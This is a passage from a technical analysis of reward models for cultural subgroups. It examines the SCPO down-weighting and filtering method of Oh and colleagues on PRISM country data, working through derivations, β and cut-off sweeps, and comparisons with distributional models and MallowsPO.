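A distributional reward model addresses this by predicting a range of rewards for each answer. In one version, Zhang and colleagues treat each answer's reward as a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. The difference between two rewards then also has a distribution, which they divide into labels for a tie (−0.5 to 0.5), a slight preference (0.5 to 1.5 in either direction), and a strong preference (beyond 1.5 in either direction). Training brings the predicted share of each label close to the share annotators gave it.

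Suppose a pair's average difference is zero. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will call the pair a tie. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts that 20% will call it a tie and 23% will strongly prefer each response. An ordinary reward model would give the pair the same gap in both cases.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the models identified divided pairs. Here, AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen high-agreement pair, so guessing scores 0.5. On MultiPref, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes scored 0.46 and the normal-distribution model scored 0.62. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65, while the best single-score model scored 0.49. Accuracy at predicting annotators' choices barely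 changed. These gains are useful, but even the two better models rank such pairs wrongly more than a third of the time, so they are too weak to decide on their own which labels to keep.

Distributional training needs several raters per pair or a substitute for them. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, used a language model to simulate ten judgments for each training pair. They changed the loss so that the reward model had to produce a larger gap between the two responses' scores where the simulated judges were unanimous. On 25 PRISM pairs, the correlation between the model's predictions and human estimates of what other people would prefer rose from 0.47 to 0.66. The simulated judges may misrepresent the people whose disagreement they replace.

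### Whether strong disagreements are less genuine

Oh and colleagues justify down-weighting by how strongly the global model disagrees with the annotator. If g is just below 0.5, they argue, the global model only slightly favors the other response, and the annotator's choice may reflect a subtle but genuine cultural difference. If g is near zero, the annotator contradicts a strong global consensus, and the label is more likely to be noise. They say this follows from treating labels as a mixture of genuine preferences and errors, but they do not specify how common each is at different values of g.

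The claim depends on those rates. In the notation used above, the odds that a disagreement is genuine are

(d / (1 − d)) ÷ (f / (1 − f)).

Suppose annotators' preferences really differ from the global model's on 40% of pairs where the model is nearly indifferent, but on only 10% of pairs where it is confident. If annotators flip 15% of labels in both cases, the share of disagreements that reflect a real difference falls from 79% on the nearly indifferent pairs to 39% on the confident ones. Oh and colleagues expect this kind of fall. But annotators may flip fewer labels when one answer is clearly better. If they flip 29% of labels on the nearly indifferent pairs and 5% on the confident ones, the share rises from 62% to 68%. Oh and colleagues point out that preferences become more deterministic when two answers differ substantially, which is a reason to expect fewer flips on such pairs.

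Their argument also assumes that a large reward gap reflects a consensus, but *Diverging Preferences* found that reward models produced large gaps even on pairs that divided annotators. In the Japanese example, g is close to zero because the global model failed badly, so the pair would receive almost no weight even though the annotator was right.

To test the claim, researchers could sort disagreeing pairs by g and have them relabeled. The original annotators would judge the pairs again to reveal slips, and several of their compatriots would judge them to reveal personal tastes. If the claim is correct, both groups should side with the original label less often as g approaches zero. A panel of American and British annotators would also need to judge the pairs. If they too sided with the original label on the pairs with g closest to zero, the disagreement would reflect an error in the global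 model. Oh and colleagues report no test of this kind.

### The missing comparison with majority users

Oh and colleagues excluded American and British participants, who would have been the most useful control. A global model also disagrees with majority annotators, and without knowing how often, we can't tell how much of the 41% disagreement rate in the seven countries is related to culture. If the rate for American and British users were 40%, very little of the disagreement would need a cultural explanation, but much more would if the rate were 25%.

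A researcher could make this comparison without collecting new labels by running the same two reward models on the pairs from PRISM's American and British samples. Each sample has 300 people, according to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

Several results suggest that the majority's disagreement rate would be high. The OpenAssistant model was 59% accurate on its own held-back questions, so it disagreed with 41% of those choices, the same rate as in the seven countries. The match is partly a coincidence, since the prompts and answers were different. *PEBS* (2026) offers a closer comparison. It reports on a reward model trained on 21,474 PRISM pairs from participants in all countries, including Britain and the United States. The model was 64% accurate on 278 people whose ratings it had not seen, so it disagreed with them on 36% of pairs. Tülu, which had no special preparation for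 PRISM, disagrees on 37% in the seven countries.

There is also direct evidence that the global model makes errors. The correlation of 0.47 that Padmakumar and colleagues measured before changing the loss came from an OpenAssistant reward model of the same DeBERTa-v3 type. Three annotators had estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, and the model's predictions missed their estimates by 28 percentage points on average. It did worst on unfamiliar prompts with several good answers, where the correlation was 0.25. The sample was small and the estimates were guesses, but they were about people in general and not about any particular country, so culture is unlikely to explain the errors.

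*PRISM-X* suggests the same thing. The researchers brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later and had them talk to several language models without knowing which was which. Participants preferred a model trained on everybody's pooled PRISM ratings to a generic one. A model that also adapted to each person's own ratings did only marginally better than the pooled one. Much of what the generic model got wrong was therefore common to many participants. The experiment concerned assistants and individuals, so a comparison of reward models for different countries might give a different result.

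Even with the control, subtracting one group's disagreement rate from the other's would give only a net figure. Suppose the global model disagrees with 38% of American and British labels and 41% of Canadian ones. The three-point difference could be the net result of ten points of distinctively Canadian disagreement and seven points where the model fits Canadians better. The prompts also differ between the groups, because participants chose their own topics. The cleanest comparison would have both groups judge the same pairs.

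### Telling the causes apart

Asking people to label the same answers again is the most direct check for slips and passing tastes. It can't separate a stable personal taste from an error in the global model, however, because the disagreement persists in both cases. *PRISM-X* shows that people can be brought back after two years, but its participants held new conversations instead of judging their old answers again.

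Several raters from the same country can show whether a preference is shared, which a single rater cannot. In the earlier example, where 20% of pairs have a real difference and annotators flip 15% of labels, 41% of the disagreements are errors. If three compatriots judge each pair and the majority decides, the figure falls to 21%, and with five to 10%. This assumes that they share the same real preference and make independent mistakes. More raters also show how a group divides. Xu and colleagues cite a language task in which 100 annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another: 82 said yes, 17 called the relationship neutral and one saw a contradiction. The single vote may be a slip, but 17 people are unlikely to have made the same one.

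Score gaps are easier to get, since PRISM already contains them. A developer could keep only pairs on which the annotator's scores differ by at least 20 points, for example, which would remove the Chilean's one-point preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only strong preferences to train and test its model for this reason. If the flip rates estimated from its repeated labels are right, and real differences make up 20% of pairs in both cases, using strong rather than slight preferences would reduce the share of disagreements that are errors from 62% to 41%. But strong preferences may often concern answers that anyone would find clearly good or bad, so a high cut-off could discard subtle cultural differences along with the noise. It also wouldn't correct errors in the global model.

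Using more than one global model helps with that last problem. On the same Canadian test pairs, the OpenAssistant model disagrees with 40% of labels and Tülu with 31%. For Chile, the rates are 45% and 36%. The annotators and answers are the same for both models, so the nine-point differences come entirely from the models. Mexico has the highest rate under both, at 48%, which makes a real difference there more plausible, although its test set is very small.

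Agreement between two models is limited evidence, because they may share training data and mistakes. Elle ranked American demographic groups by how well each of seven reward models matched their survey opinions, then compared the rankings across models. The rankings were very similar for income groups, with an average correlation of 0.91, but almost unrelated for citizenship groups, with an average of 0.05. So the choice of global model may matter especially for categories close to nationality.

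These checks are still needed when no model can predict a label, or when an annotator often disagrees with the rest. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict how individual people will rate a text, using 46 English datasets on subjects such as hate speech, sentiment and politeness. For each annotator, they calculated how often other people gave the same text a different rating. Predictions were less accurate for annotators who disagreed with others more often. An increase of one standard deviation in disagreement went with an increase in mean squared error of 0.025 times the square of the rating range, or 250 on a 100-point scale. The number of ratings a person had supplied made no significant difference.

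The study is correlational, and its measure of disagreement does not distinguish careful people with unpopular opinions from careless people. Someone who flips a fifth of their labels at random will disagree with others more often and be harder to predict. The algorithms were also not reward models. But if the pattern holds for preference pairs, a subgroup's genuine disagreements will be among the labels that models predict worst, and a developer who discards unpredictable labels will discard many of those disagreements.

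## Giving disagreeing pairs less weight

SCPO handles a disagreeing pair by multiplying its loss by a number between 0 and 1. This number is the pair's weight, and it shrinks as the global model becomes more confident in the answer that the annotator rejected. In terms of g, the probability that the global model gives to the preferred answer, Oh and colleagues define it as

weight = min(g / (1 − g), 1)^(1/β).

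The fraction g / (1 − g) is the global model's odds in favour of the annotator's choice. For an agreeing pair, the odds are above one, so the minimum caps the weight at one and the pair counts in full. For a disagreeing pair, the odds are below one, and the weight is the odds adjusted by the exponent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds equal e raised to the difference between the two global rewards, so a developer can compute the weight directly from the scores. For the Nietzsche pair, the difference is −0.89 − 0.51 = −1.40, and e^−1.40 is 0.25. With β at 1, the Canadian's choice therefore counts a quarter as much as a choice the global model agrees with.

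The setting β controls how sharply the weight falls. (It is separate from the drift penalty in RLHF, also written β.) The Nietzsche pair's weight is 0.06 at β = 0.5, 0.50 at β = 2, and 0.70 at β = 4. A very large β brings every weight close to one, which is nearly the same as plain training. *Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, the earlier draft, uses the same formula without the exponent, which is equivalent to setting β to 1.

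The weight then goes in front of the ranking loss:

loss = −weight × log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)).

The frozen global model supplies the weight, while r is the score from the copy the developer is training. The weight stays the same throughout training, even if the copy's scores come to match the annotator's preferences.

Anyone implementing the method should follow the paper's formula rather than its verbal definition. Oh and colleagues write that a preference is "divergent" when g, the global model's probability for the preferred answer, is high, and that divergent preferences get less weight. But a high g means agreement, so the definition, taken literally, would discount the agreeing pairs. The formula, the worked examples and the rest of the paper's argument all discount pairs with a low g, and the earlier draft doesn't contain the faulty definition.

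### Which pairs pull hardest

Fine-tuning starts from the global model, so in plain training a pair first pulls on the rewards with a strength of 1 − g. SCPO multiplies this by the weight. With β at 1, a disagreeing pair's first pull is

(g / (1 − g)) × (1 − g) = g,

and an agreeing pair's is 1 − g. Both cases fit one expression, min(g, 1 − g), which is largest when g is 0.5. The table applies it to pairs that Oh and colleagues print with their global rewards.

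| Question, and country of the participant | g | Weight | First pull, plain training | First pull, SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Japanese when old (Canada) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Was Nietzsche wrong? (Canada) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Why not cheat in exams? (Chile) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Gender studies in schools (New Zealand) | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| A confrontational coworker (Canada) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
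| Is Joe Biden too old? (Canada) | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mowing a lawn (Israel) | 0.9996 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

In plain training, pairs where the annotator contradicts a confident global model have the most influence, while in SCPO the most influential pairs are those where the global model is nearly undecided. Other settings shift this peak. At β = 4, for instance, pairs with g = 0.25 have the most influence.

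Giving more weight to pairs that the global model scores about equally fits Oh and colleagues' expectation that subtle cultural differences show up in those pairs. But the scores will often be close because the two answers are about equally good, and then the label may mean little. The formula has no term for the strength of the annotator's preference, so the Chilean's one-point preference between the exam answers gets twice the weight of the Canadian's 40-point preference in the Nietzsche pair.

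### What the weighted model learns

The first pull determines only where training begins, but where it ends matters more. The end point follows from the balance of pulls that made the pooled model settle at 0.80. Oh and colleagues do not derive this result, but the derivation takes only a few lines.

Let Q be the share of the subgroup that prefers answer A, and let s be the probability that the trained model gives to A. Labels in favour of A have weight w_A, and labels in favour of B have weight w_B. Training stops moving when the two sides pull equally hard:

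Q × w_A × (1 − s) = (1 − Q) × w_B × s.

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

ln(s / (1 − s)) = ln(Q / (1 − Q)) + ln(w_A / w_B).

For any weights, not only SCPO's, the learned log-odds equal the subgroup's log-odds plus the logarithm of the ratio of the two weights. If the weights are equal, the second term is zero and the model learns Q.

SCPO gives a weight of one to labels on the global model's side and a smaller weight to labels on the other side. If P is the global model's probability for A, the ratio w_A / w_B works out as (P / (1 − P))^(1/β), whichever answer the global model ranks first. The rule then becomes

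learned log-odds = subgroup's log-odds + (global model's log-odds) / β.

Down-weighting multiplies the subgroup's preference odds by the global model's. Suppose the global model gives A a probability of 0.2 while 60% of the subgroup prefers A. The subgroup's odds are 1.5 and the global model's are 0.25. Their product is 0.375, which is a probability of 0.27, so the subgroup reward model ranks B first even though most of the subgroup prefers A. If 90% of the subgroup prefers A, the odds are 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 and the probability is 0.69, so the model ranks A first, but by a smaller margin than the subgroup does.

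| P (global model) | Q (subgroup) | Learned, plain training | Learned, β = 1 | Learned, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The third row is the invented case in which 70% of Canadians prefer the non-committal answer about Nietzsche. With β at 1, training first moves the model towards that answer, because every label initially pulls with the same strength of 0.20 and more labels favour it. But the model stops at 0.63, before the ranking changes. With β at 2, the ranking does change, but only by a small margin.

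In the fourth row, the subgroup and the global model rank the answers the same way, but the subgroup is less sure. Plain training would lower the model's probability for A from 0.80 to 0.60. Down-weighting raises it to 0.86, so the subgroup's model is more confident than either the subgroup or the global model. Accuracy doesn't measure this change in confidence, but an assistant trained on the scores would be less likely to give the answer that 40% of the subgroup prefers.

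### When a minority preference survives

A subgroup's preference survives if its log-odds exceed the global model's opposing log-odds divided by β. At β = 1, this means the share of the subgroup that favours its answer must exceed the global model's probability for the other answer. If the global model gives A a probability of 0.80, more than 80% of Canadians would have to prefer B. The required share is 94% at β = 0.5, 67% at β = 2 and 59% at β = 4.

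The condition is almost impossible to meet where the global model is badly wrong. In the Japanese example at β = 1, about 998 in every 1,000 Canadian labels would have to favour the proper reply for the subgroup model to correct the global model's error.

Labeling mistakes make it even harder for a subgroup's preference to prevail. Suppose every member of a subgroup really prefers A, the global model gives A a probability of 0.2, and annotators flip some of their labels by accident. If they flip 15%, the learned probability is 0.59. If they flip 29%, the rate estimated earlier for slight preferences, it falls to 0.38, which is below one half even though every member prefers A. SCPO is supposed to protect a subgroup model from noisy labels, but the noise makes it easier for the global model to override the subgroup.

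Relying on the global model is statistically reasonable when labels are few. Ten labels split six to four are weak evidence of what most Canadians prefer, so a cautious statistician would combine them with prior knowledge. But a prior's influence normally fades as evidence accumulates. With P at 0.2 and a prior equivalent to ten labels, a six-to-four split gives an estimate of 0.40, while a split of 6,000 to 4,000 gives almost exactly 0.60. SCPO's weights do not depend on the number of labels, so they lead towards 0.27 in both cases.

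### Weighting during training or afterwards

The rule also suggests a simpler way to reach the same target. Because log-odds are differences between rewards, SCPO's ideal reward for an answer is the plain subgroup model's reward plus 1/β times the global model's reward. A developer could train the subgroup model without weights and combine the two rewards this way afterwards. They would then be able to try different values of β without retraining and see how far each one moves the model away from the subgroup.

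Research on other classifiers gives some reason to prefer this order. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) studied a common practice in medical diagnosis, in which developers weight the more serious mistake more heavily during training. One model was trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with pneumonia cases weighted 99 to 1. Training without the weights and adjusting the predictions afterwards gave a lower weighted loss than training with them, at every stage of training and in every run. A second test on a standard set of images led to the same conclusion. Autor and colleagues explain that weighting shifts the final decision correctly but reduces how much the model gains from learning to tell the cases apart. It is unknown whether the result carries over to SCPO, because their weights depended on the class and not on a second model's scores, and Oh and colleagues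 did not compare SCPO with adding the rewards afterwards.

### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit every pair of answers separately. Real training meets neither condition. In PRISM, only one rater labels each pair, so no pair has conflicting labels. Opposing labels can affect the same prediction only indirectly, when the model treats different pairs as similar.

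A large enough network can avoid even that trade-off by memorising every label. Once it ranks all its training pairs correctly, it can reduce every pair's loss at once by widening its reward gaps, so the weights no longer determine which pairs it fits at the expense of others. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training a network to distinguish cats from dogs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed the predictions early on, but after many passes through the data, they had no clear relationship to the share of test images the network labelled as dogs. The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases.

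L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, could restore part of the effect, but the strength of the weighting then depended on an unrelated setting. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) later re-tested this and found that L2 regularisation restored the effect on a balanced image task but not when one class was much rarer than the other. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) also lists this as a limitation of class-weighted losses.

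Oh and colleagues trained for far fewer passes than the thousand in the cat-and-dog experiment. Their Tülu runs used batches of eight pairs for at most 1,024 steps. If about 15% of the pairs are test pairs, an average country has roughly 1,800 training pairs, so the longest run on the full data would cover them four or five times. The weights probably still had much of their effect after so few passes. The OpenAssistant results are consistent with this. Weighting with β at 1 reversed 18% of the global model's mismatches with the annotators, compared with 27% for plain fine-tuning. The size of the effect depends on when training stops as well as on β.

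### The β sweep

Oh and colleagues trained OpenAssistant models with eleven values of β from 0.25 to 4. The table shows results for seven of these values, averaged over the seven countries. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies for each country. They split the change from the global model's overall accuracy of 58.5% into points gained by reversing mismatches and points lost by abandoning matches.

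| β | Overall accuracy | Disagreement accuracy | Points gained | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60.3% | 18.6% | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.50 | 61.5% | 23.1% | 9.5 | 6.6 |
| 1.00 | 63.7% | 29.0% | 12.2 | 7.0 |
| 1.10 | 63.8% | 31.2% | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| 1.50 | 63.4% | 30.6% | 12.9 | 8.0 |
| 2.00 | 62.3% | 34.9% | 14.5 | 10.8 |
| 4.00 | 60.6% | 37.9% | 15.9 | 13.9 |

Disagreement accuracy roughly doubles as the weighting gets gentler, which is the direction the rule predicts. Overall accuracy rises and then falls. Between weighting values of 0.25 and 1, the model ranks many more disagreeing pairs correctly and gets few additional agreeing pairs wrong. Between 1.5 and 4, it gains another three points from disagreeing pairs but loses about six on agreeing pairs.

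The sweep did not test down-weighting alone, so it does not show that a β near 1 is best for that method. Oh and colleagues appear to have run it after a filter had dropped every pair with g of 0.70 or more. Their appendix swaps the symbols for the two settings, but the results at β = 1 match those for the 0.70 cut-off in every country and on both measures. Where the global model was confident, the filter removed the labels that agreed with it and left only those that contradicted it, so giving the remaining labels less weight partly made up for the missing ones.

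Without a filter, the rule gives no reason to expect down-weighting to improve accuracy when data are plentiful, because plain training would already give the top rank to the answer that most of the subgroup's labels favour. In the unfiltered OpenAssistant runs, down-weighting did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, averaging 61.1% against 62.1%.

The exact peak at β = 1.10 also means little, because all the averages from β = 0.90 to 1.50 lie within half a percentage point of each other. The country figures correspond to whole numbers of test pairs, which suggests a single training run for each setting, and they move erratically. Mexico's figure falls from 69.7% at 0.90 to 64.8% at 1.00, then rises to 67.2% at 1.10, changes of only six and three pairs.

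Some countries differ by more than that. South Africa falls from 67.3% at β = 1.10 to 57.7% at β = 4, and Australia from 60.1% to 52.6%. New Zealand has its best result, 63.2%, at β = 4. Oh and colleagues suggest that heavy down-weighting removes useful information for New Zealand. That is plausible, and it fits a subgroup whose disagreements are more widely shared, but New Zealand's result at β = 4 is only four test pairs better than its result at β = 1.50.

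### Outliers and strongly held views

The main argument for down-weighting concerns the most divergent pairs. Oh and colleagues assign each response a divergence score and print three examples from the top 5%. One, with a score of 129, is the cheesecake answer that turns into program code. Another, at 152, replies to someone who feels no connection to Christmas with a profane story about a mother passing out over her wine. The third, at 205, gives a political opinion. If these scores are the global model's odds against the annotator's choice, as their range suggests, the three pairs have weights between 0.005 and 0.008 at β = 1. In plain training, such pairs would affect the model almost as much as any pair can. Oh and colleagues consider down-weighting a safeguard against a model built to represent a culture spreading biased or harmful content in that culture's name.

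The political example shows that the formula can discount a sincere preference. A participant asked what the model disliked about the National party, and it answered that it was "a party for white middle aged men and women". Oh and colleagues label this "Unwarranted Opinions". The answer may be unfair, but the question asked for an opinion, and a supporter of a rival party might sincerely prefer it. Its divergence score is much higher than that of the malformed cheesecake answer, so the formula discounts it more. Since the weight depends only on g, the formula does not distinguish a strongly held minority view from a careless click or a broken answer, and a community's weight approaches zero as its view departs further from the pooled preferences.

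Oh and colleagues acknowledge part of this, saying that the weighting responds to the size of a disagreement and does not sort content into good and bad. They do not estimate how many of the highly divergent pairs contain malformed or offensive text, and three selected examples are not enough to tell. The discount also does not help when the global model itself scores bad text higher, because a pair keeps its full weight if the annotator and the global model both rank the offensive answer first. A developer worried about profanity or stray code could check the text for them directly, without reducing the weight of unpopular opinions.

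The paper's own examples also undercut a second claimed benefit. Oh and colleagues write that the discounted preferences often favour ambiguous or evasive answers, so discounting them keeps the model from becoming overly cautious. The Nietzsche pair fits this description. But another Canadian, who asked what could be done about inequality of wealth, preferred an answer that declined to give personal opinions, by 92 points to 17. The global model also ranked that answer first, so the pair has the full weight of 1. In these two examples, the weight depends on the global model's ranking and not on whether the preferred answer is evasive.

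### Weighting by agreement among people

Oh and colleagues cite Mallows-DPO as an earlier method that uses weights. The published version, *MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), starts from the observation that people agree about some prompts much more than others. Nearly everyone gives the same answer to "1 + 1 = ?", while the best American city to live in is a matter of taste. The method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

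Each prompt gets a dispersion index φ between 0 and 1. A value near 0 means that people agree on the ranking of the answers, and a value near 1 means that any answer is about as good as another. In the version closest to ordinary DPO, the loss is

loss = −log σ(c × gap), where c = −2 ln φ.

The gap is the difference between the rewards implied by the language model's own probabilities for the two answers. The value of c is large when people agree and close to zero when they disagree widely, so prompts with wide disagreement have little influence on training.

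*MallowsPO* resembles SCPO only to a limited extent. SCPO's weight depends on which answer the annotator chose, so two people who disagree about the same answers can get different weights. In *MallowsPO*, c depends on the prompt, so both people get the same value. It also multiplies the gap inside the sigmoid function σ, rather than multiplying the loss. At the optimum, c × gap equals the log-odds of the share of people who prefer A. If that share is 60%, the log-odds are 0.41, and the gap is 0.81 when c is 0.5 and 0.20 when c is 2. Changing c changes the size of the gap, but A stays ahead for any positive c. In this idealised setting, a factor that is the same for both sides cannot reverse a majority's preference, whereas SCPO's weight can.

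Chen and colleagues estimate φ from the entropy of the language model's next-word predictions, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible words. They scale the estimates so that the average c is 1, as in ordinary DPO. The estimate matched the true dispersion in a simulation where they generated the rankings from the assumed model. But despite the method's rationale, the estimate does not measure agreement among people. With real prompts, high entropy may only mean that one answer can be worded in many ways. A model trained mainly on one population's text may also confidently predict an answer that another population rejects.

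In tests with a small language model, GPT-4 preferred this version's answers to those from ordinary DPO in 51% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and settings. Chen and colleagues tested general assistants and did not report results for any minority. They also did not establish why the method does better than DPO or how much the dispersion index contributes.

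## Training only on the pairs that disagree

SCPO can drop pairs before it weights the rest. The filter keeps a pair only if g, the probability that the global model assigns to the annotator's choice, is below a cut-off τ. With τ at 0.5, the filter keeps the Nietzsche pair (g = 0.20) and drops the pair about whether Joe Biden is too old (g = 0.75). With τ at 0.8, it keeps both.

Oh and colleagues give two reasons for filtering. First, they regard the preferences that the global model already predicts as generic, so training should concentrate on what makes a country distinctive. Second, filtering leaves less data to train on. Filtering with the OpenAssistant model keeps from 11% of the pairs at a cut-off of τ = 0.1 to 75% at τ = 0.9. They write that, as a side effect, the filter simulates a subgroup with highly unusual preferences, such as one that disagrees with the global model 90% of the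 time. At τ = 0.5, the simulated subgroup disagrees with the global model every time.

### What one-sided labels teach

Suppose the global model gives answer A a probability of P = 0.2, and a fraction Q = 0.1 of the subgroup prefers A. The global model and the subgroup then both rank B first. If 100 subgroup members label the two answers, the 90 who choose B produce pairs with g = 0.8, which the filter drops. The 10 who choose A produce pairs with g = 0.2, which the filter keeps. The training set then has 10 pairs that favor A and none that favor B, so the trained model learns to rank A first, even though 90% of the subgroup prefers B.

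The outcome would be the same if Q were 0.01 or 0.99. Dropping a label is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero in the general rule for weighted training. The ratio of the two weights is then infinite, so the subgroup's log-odds no longer affect the result. The reward gap also has no finite optimum, because the loss on ten unanimous labels keeps falling as the gap widens.

At τ = 0.5, a model can therefore fit the whole training set by reversing the global model's ranking of every pair. Oh and colleagues do not discuss this solution, but training can find it easily. A reward model typically computes its score in the last layer as a weighted sum of features of the text. Changing the sign of that sum reverses every ranking, including those of the pairs the filter removed. A flexible model could instead memorise the remaining pairs and leave its other rankings alone, but the filter has removed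 the agreeing pairs, on which a general reversal would have increased the loss.

### Results without weights

A model that exactly reversed the global model's preferences would have an overall accuracy of 100% minus the global model's. The table compares this calculated figure with the accuracy Oh and colleagues measured after filtering without weights.

| Country | Tülu: exact reversal | Tülu: filtered | OpenAssistant: exact reversal | OpenAssistant: filtered |
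|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 36.36% | 36.65% | 45.46% | 51.59% |
| South Africa | 36.65% | 35.83% | 35.94% | 39.62% |
| New Zealand | 38.44% | 43.55% | 43.45% | 52.83% |
| Australia | 33.82% | 35.85% | 40.39% | 41.77% |
| Mexico | 48.36% | 51.91% | 48.36% | 52.88% |
| Israel | 37.32% | 33.57% | 36.97% | 39.67% |
| Canada | 31.21% | 36.42% | 39.60% | 49.71% |
| Average | 37.45% | 39.11% | 41.45% | 46.87% |

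The filtered Tülu models average 39.11%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing and close to what reversing all of the unmodified model's rankings would produce. If training overturned right and wrong rankings equally often, that average implies it overturned about 93% of them. Mexico looks like an exception only because the unmodified model is right about half the time there, so reversing its rankings lowers accuracy only slightly.

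The OpenAssistant models did not go as far. They ranked 63% of the disagreeing pairs correctly, but the identity that links the two accuracies puts their agreement accuracy at only 36%. Training on the filtered pairs thus reversed the global model's correct rankings about as often as its mistakes (64% and 63%), so the accuracy on disagreeing pairs does not show that the models captured distinctive preferences. Plain fine-tuning was at least twice as likely to reverse a mistake (27%) as a correct ranking (13%).

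Filtering scores 15 points below plain fine-tuning for OpenAssistant and 24 points below for Tülu. Oh and colleagues call the filtered result "slightly worse" and suggest that filtering destabilises training. Reversal explains both the size of the drop and its consistency. Unstable training should also produce scattered results, but the published error bars for the filtered Tülu models are one point or less in every country.

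The cut-off behind the OpenAssistant figures is uncertain. The paper's described settings imply 0.5, but a later table lists the same results beside a retained share of 58.45%, which corresponds to 0.7. If 0.7 is correct, about 70% of the remaining labels still opposed the global model, and the higher cut-off may explain why the reversal was less complete than Tülu's.

### Raising the cut-off

A higher cut-off does better because it can keep labels for both answers. For two fixed answers, the filter keeps both possible labels only if P and 1 − P are both below τ. At τ = 0.7, P must therefore lie between 0.3 and 0.7. If P is 0.6, a vote for A has g = 0.6 and a vote for B has g = 0.4, so the filter keeps both and unweighted training would aim for Q. If P is 0.8, the filter still removes every vote for A.

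According to the published figures, the filter keeps 58.45% of the pairs at τ = 0.7, and 24.72% of all pairs have g below 0.3. The difference, 33.73% of all pairs, falls in the balanced range and makes up 58% of the pairs the filter keeps. The third column of the table gives the balanced share of the kept pairs for the other cut-offs. The accuracies are averages over the seven countries.

| τ | Pairs kept | Kept pairs on which either label would survive | Overall accuracy | Disagreement accuracy |
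|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.7% | 0% | 45.6% | 53.7% |
| 0.2 | 18.0% | 0% | 49.8% | 51.0% |
| 0.3 | 24.7% | 0% | 54.7% | 49.4% |
| 0.4 | 32.1% | 0% | 57.8% | 43.0% |
| 0.5 | 40.8% | 0% | 61.0% | 36.9% |
| 0.6 | 50.1% | 36% | 62.5% | 31.4% |
| 0.7 | 58.5% | 58% | 63.7% | 29.0% |
| 0.8 | 66.6% | 73% | 61.9% | 22.3% |
| 0.9 | 75.4% | 86% | 61.3% | 20.8% |
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 61.1% | 18.2% |

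Like the models in the β sweep, these models combined the filter with down-weighting, apparently with β set to 1. The table therefore shows how the cut-off affects the combined method, not what the filter does alone.

As the setting rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the points gained by correcting the global model's mistakes fall from 15.5 to 12.2, but the points lost by overturning its correct rankings fall further, from 13.0 to 7.0. Above 0.7, the gains drop to 8.6, while the losses shrink only to 5.9. The exact peak is uncertain because Mexico's accuracy alone falls from 68.9% at 0.6 to 58.2% at 0.8. Without Mexico, 0.7 is still best, but it leads 0.8 by only one point.

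Oh and colleagues describe SCPO as robust for cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.9, but its average overall accuracy ranges from 45.6% to 63.7% and is below the unmodified global model's 58.5% at every cut-off under 0.5. They attribute the poor results at 0.3 and below to insufficient training data. Too little data could leave a model close to where it started or make its rankings noisy, but it doesn't explain accuracy consistently below chance. The direction of the labels is a better explanation, because at τ = 0.1 the trained models reversed 54% of the global model's mistakes and about 60% of its correct rankings.

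### The random-filter control

As a control, Oh and colleagues drew three random subsets for each country, each as large as the set that remains at τ = 0.7, and applied the same down-weighting as in the other runs. Training on the random subsets gave an average overall accuracy of 60.26%, compared with 63.73% for the pairs the filter selected and 61.13% for down-weighting on all the pairs. Disagreement accuracy was 20.6% for the random subsets and 29.0% for the selected pairs.

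This is good evidence that the choice of pairs matters in the combined method. The selected pairs did better than random ones in six of the seven countries, by margins ranging from 1.4 points in New Zealand to 8.2 in Mexico. In South Africa, random pairs did better by 1.4 points. Oh and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from selecting pairs that diverge from the global consensus.

The control supports a narrower conclusion, that the filter restored some of the influence disagreement had lost through down-weighting. It did this by removing the agreeing pairs that counted in full. About 70% of the selected pairs are disagreeing ones, compared with roughly 41% of a random subset. A gentler weighting of the full data might have had the same effect. Plain fine-tuning on all the pairs, without weighting or filtering, reaches 62.12%, so the selected pairs' lead over the simplest alternative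 is 1.6 points instead of 3.5.

Running the random control without weights would test the filter itself. A random subset keeps votes for A and for B in their original proportions, so the target is still Q and the estimate only gets noisier, whereas removing the pairs that agree changes the target. Oh and colleagues did not run this unweighted control, but filtering without weights scored 46.87%, which suggests that filtering would score much lower than a random subset.

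### Why down-weighting rescues the filter

Adding weights to the filter raises the OpenAssistant average from 46.87% to 62.72% and the Tülu average from 39.11% to 61.36%. At τ = 0.5, every remaining label still opposes the global model, and multiplying a label's loss by a positive number does not change which answer the label favours, so the weights can't have corrected the target. The improvement depends on which rankings the model reverses before training ends.

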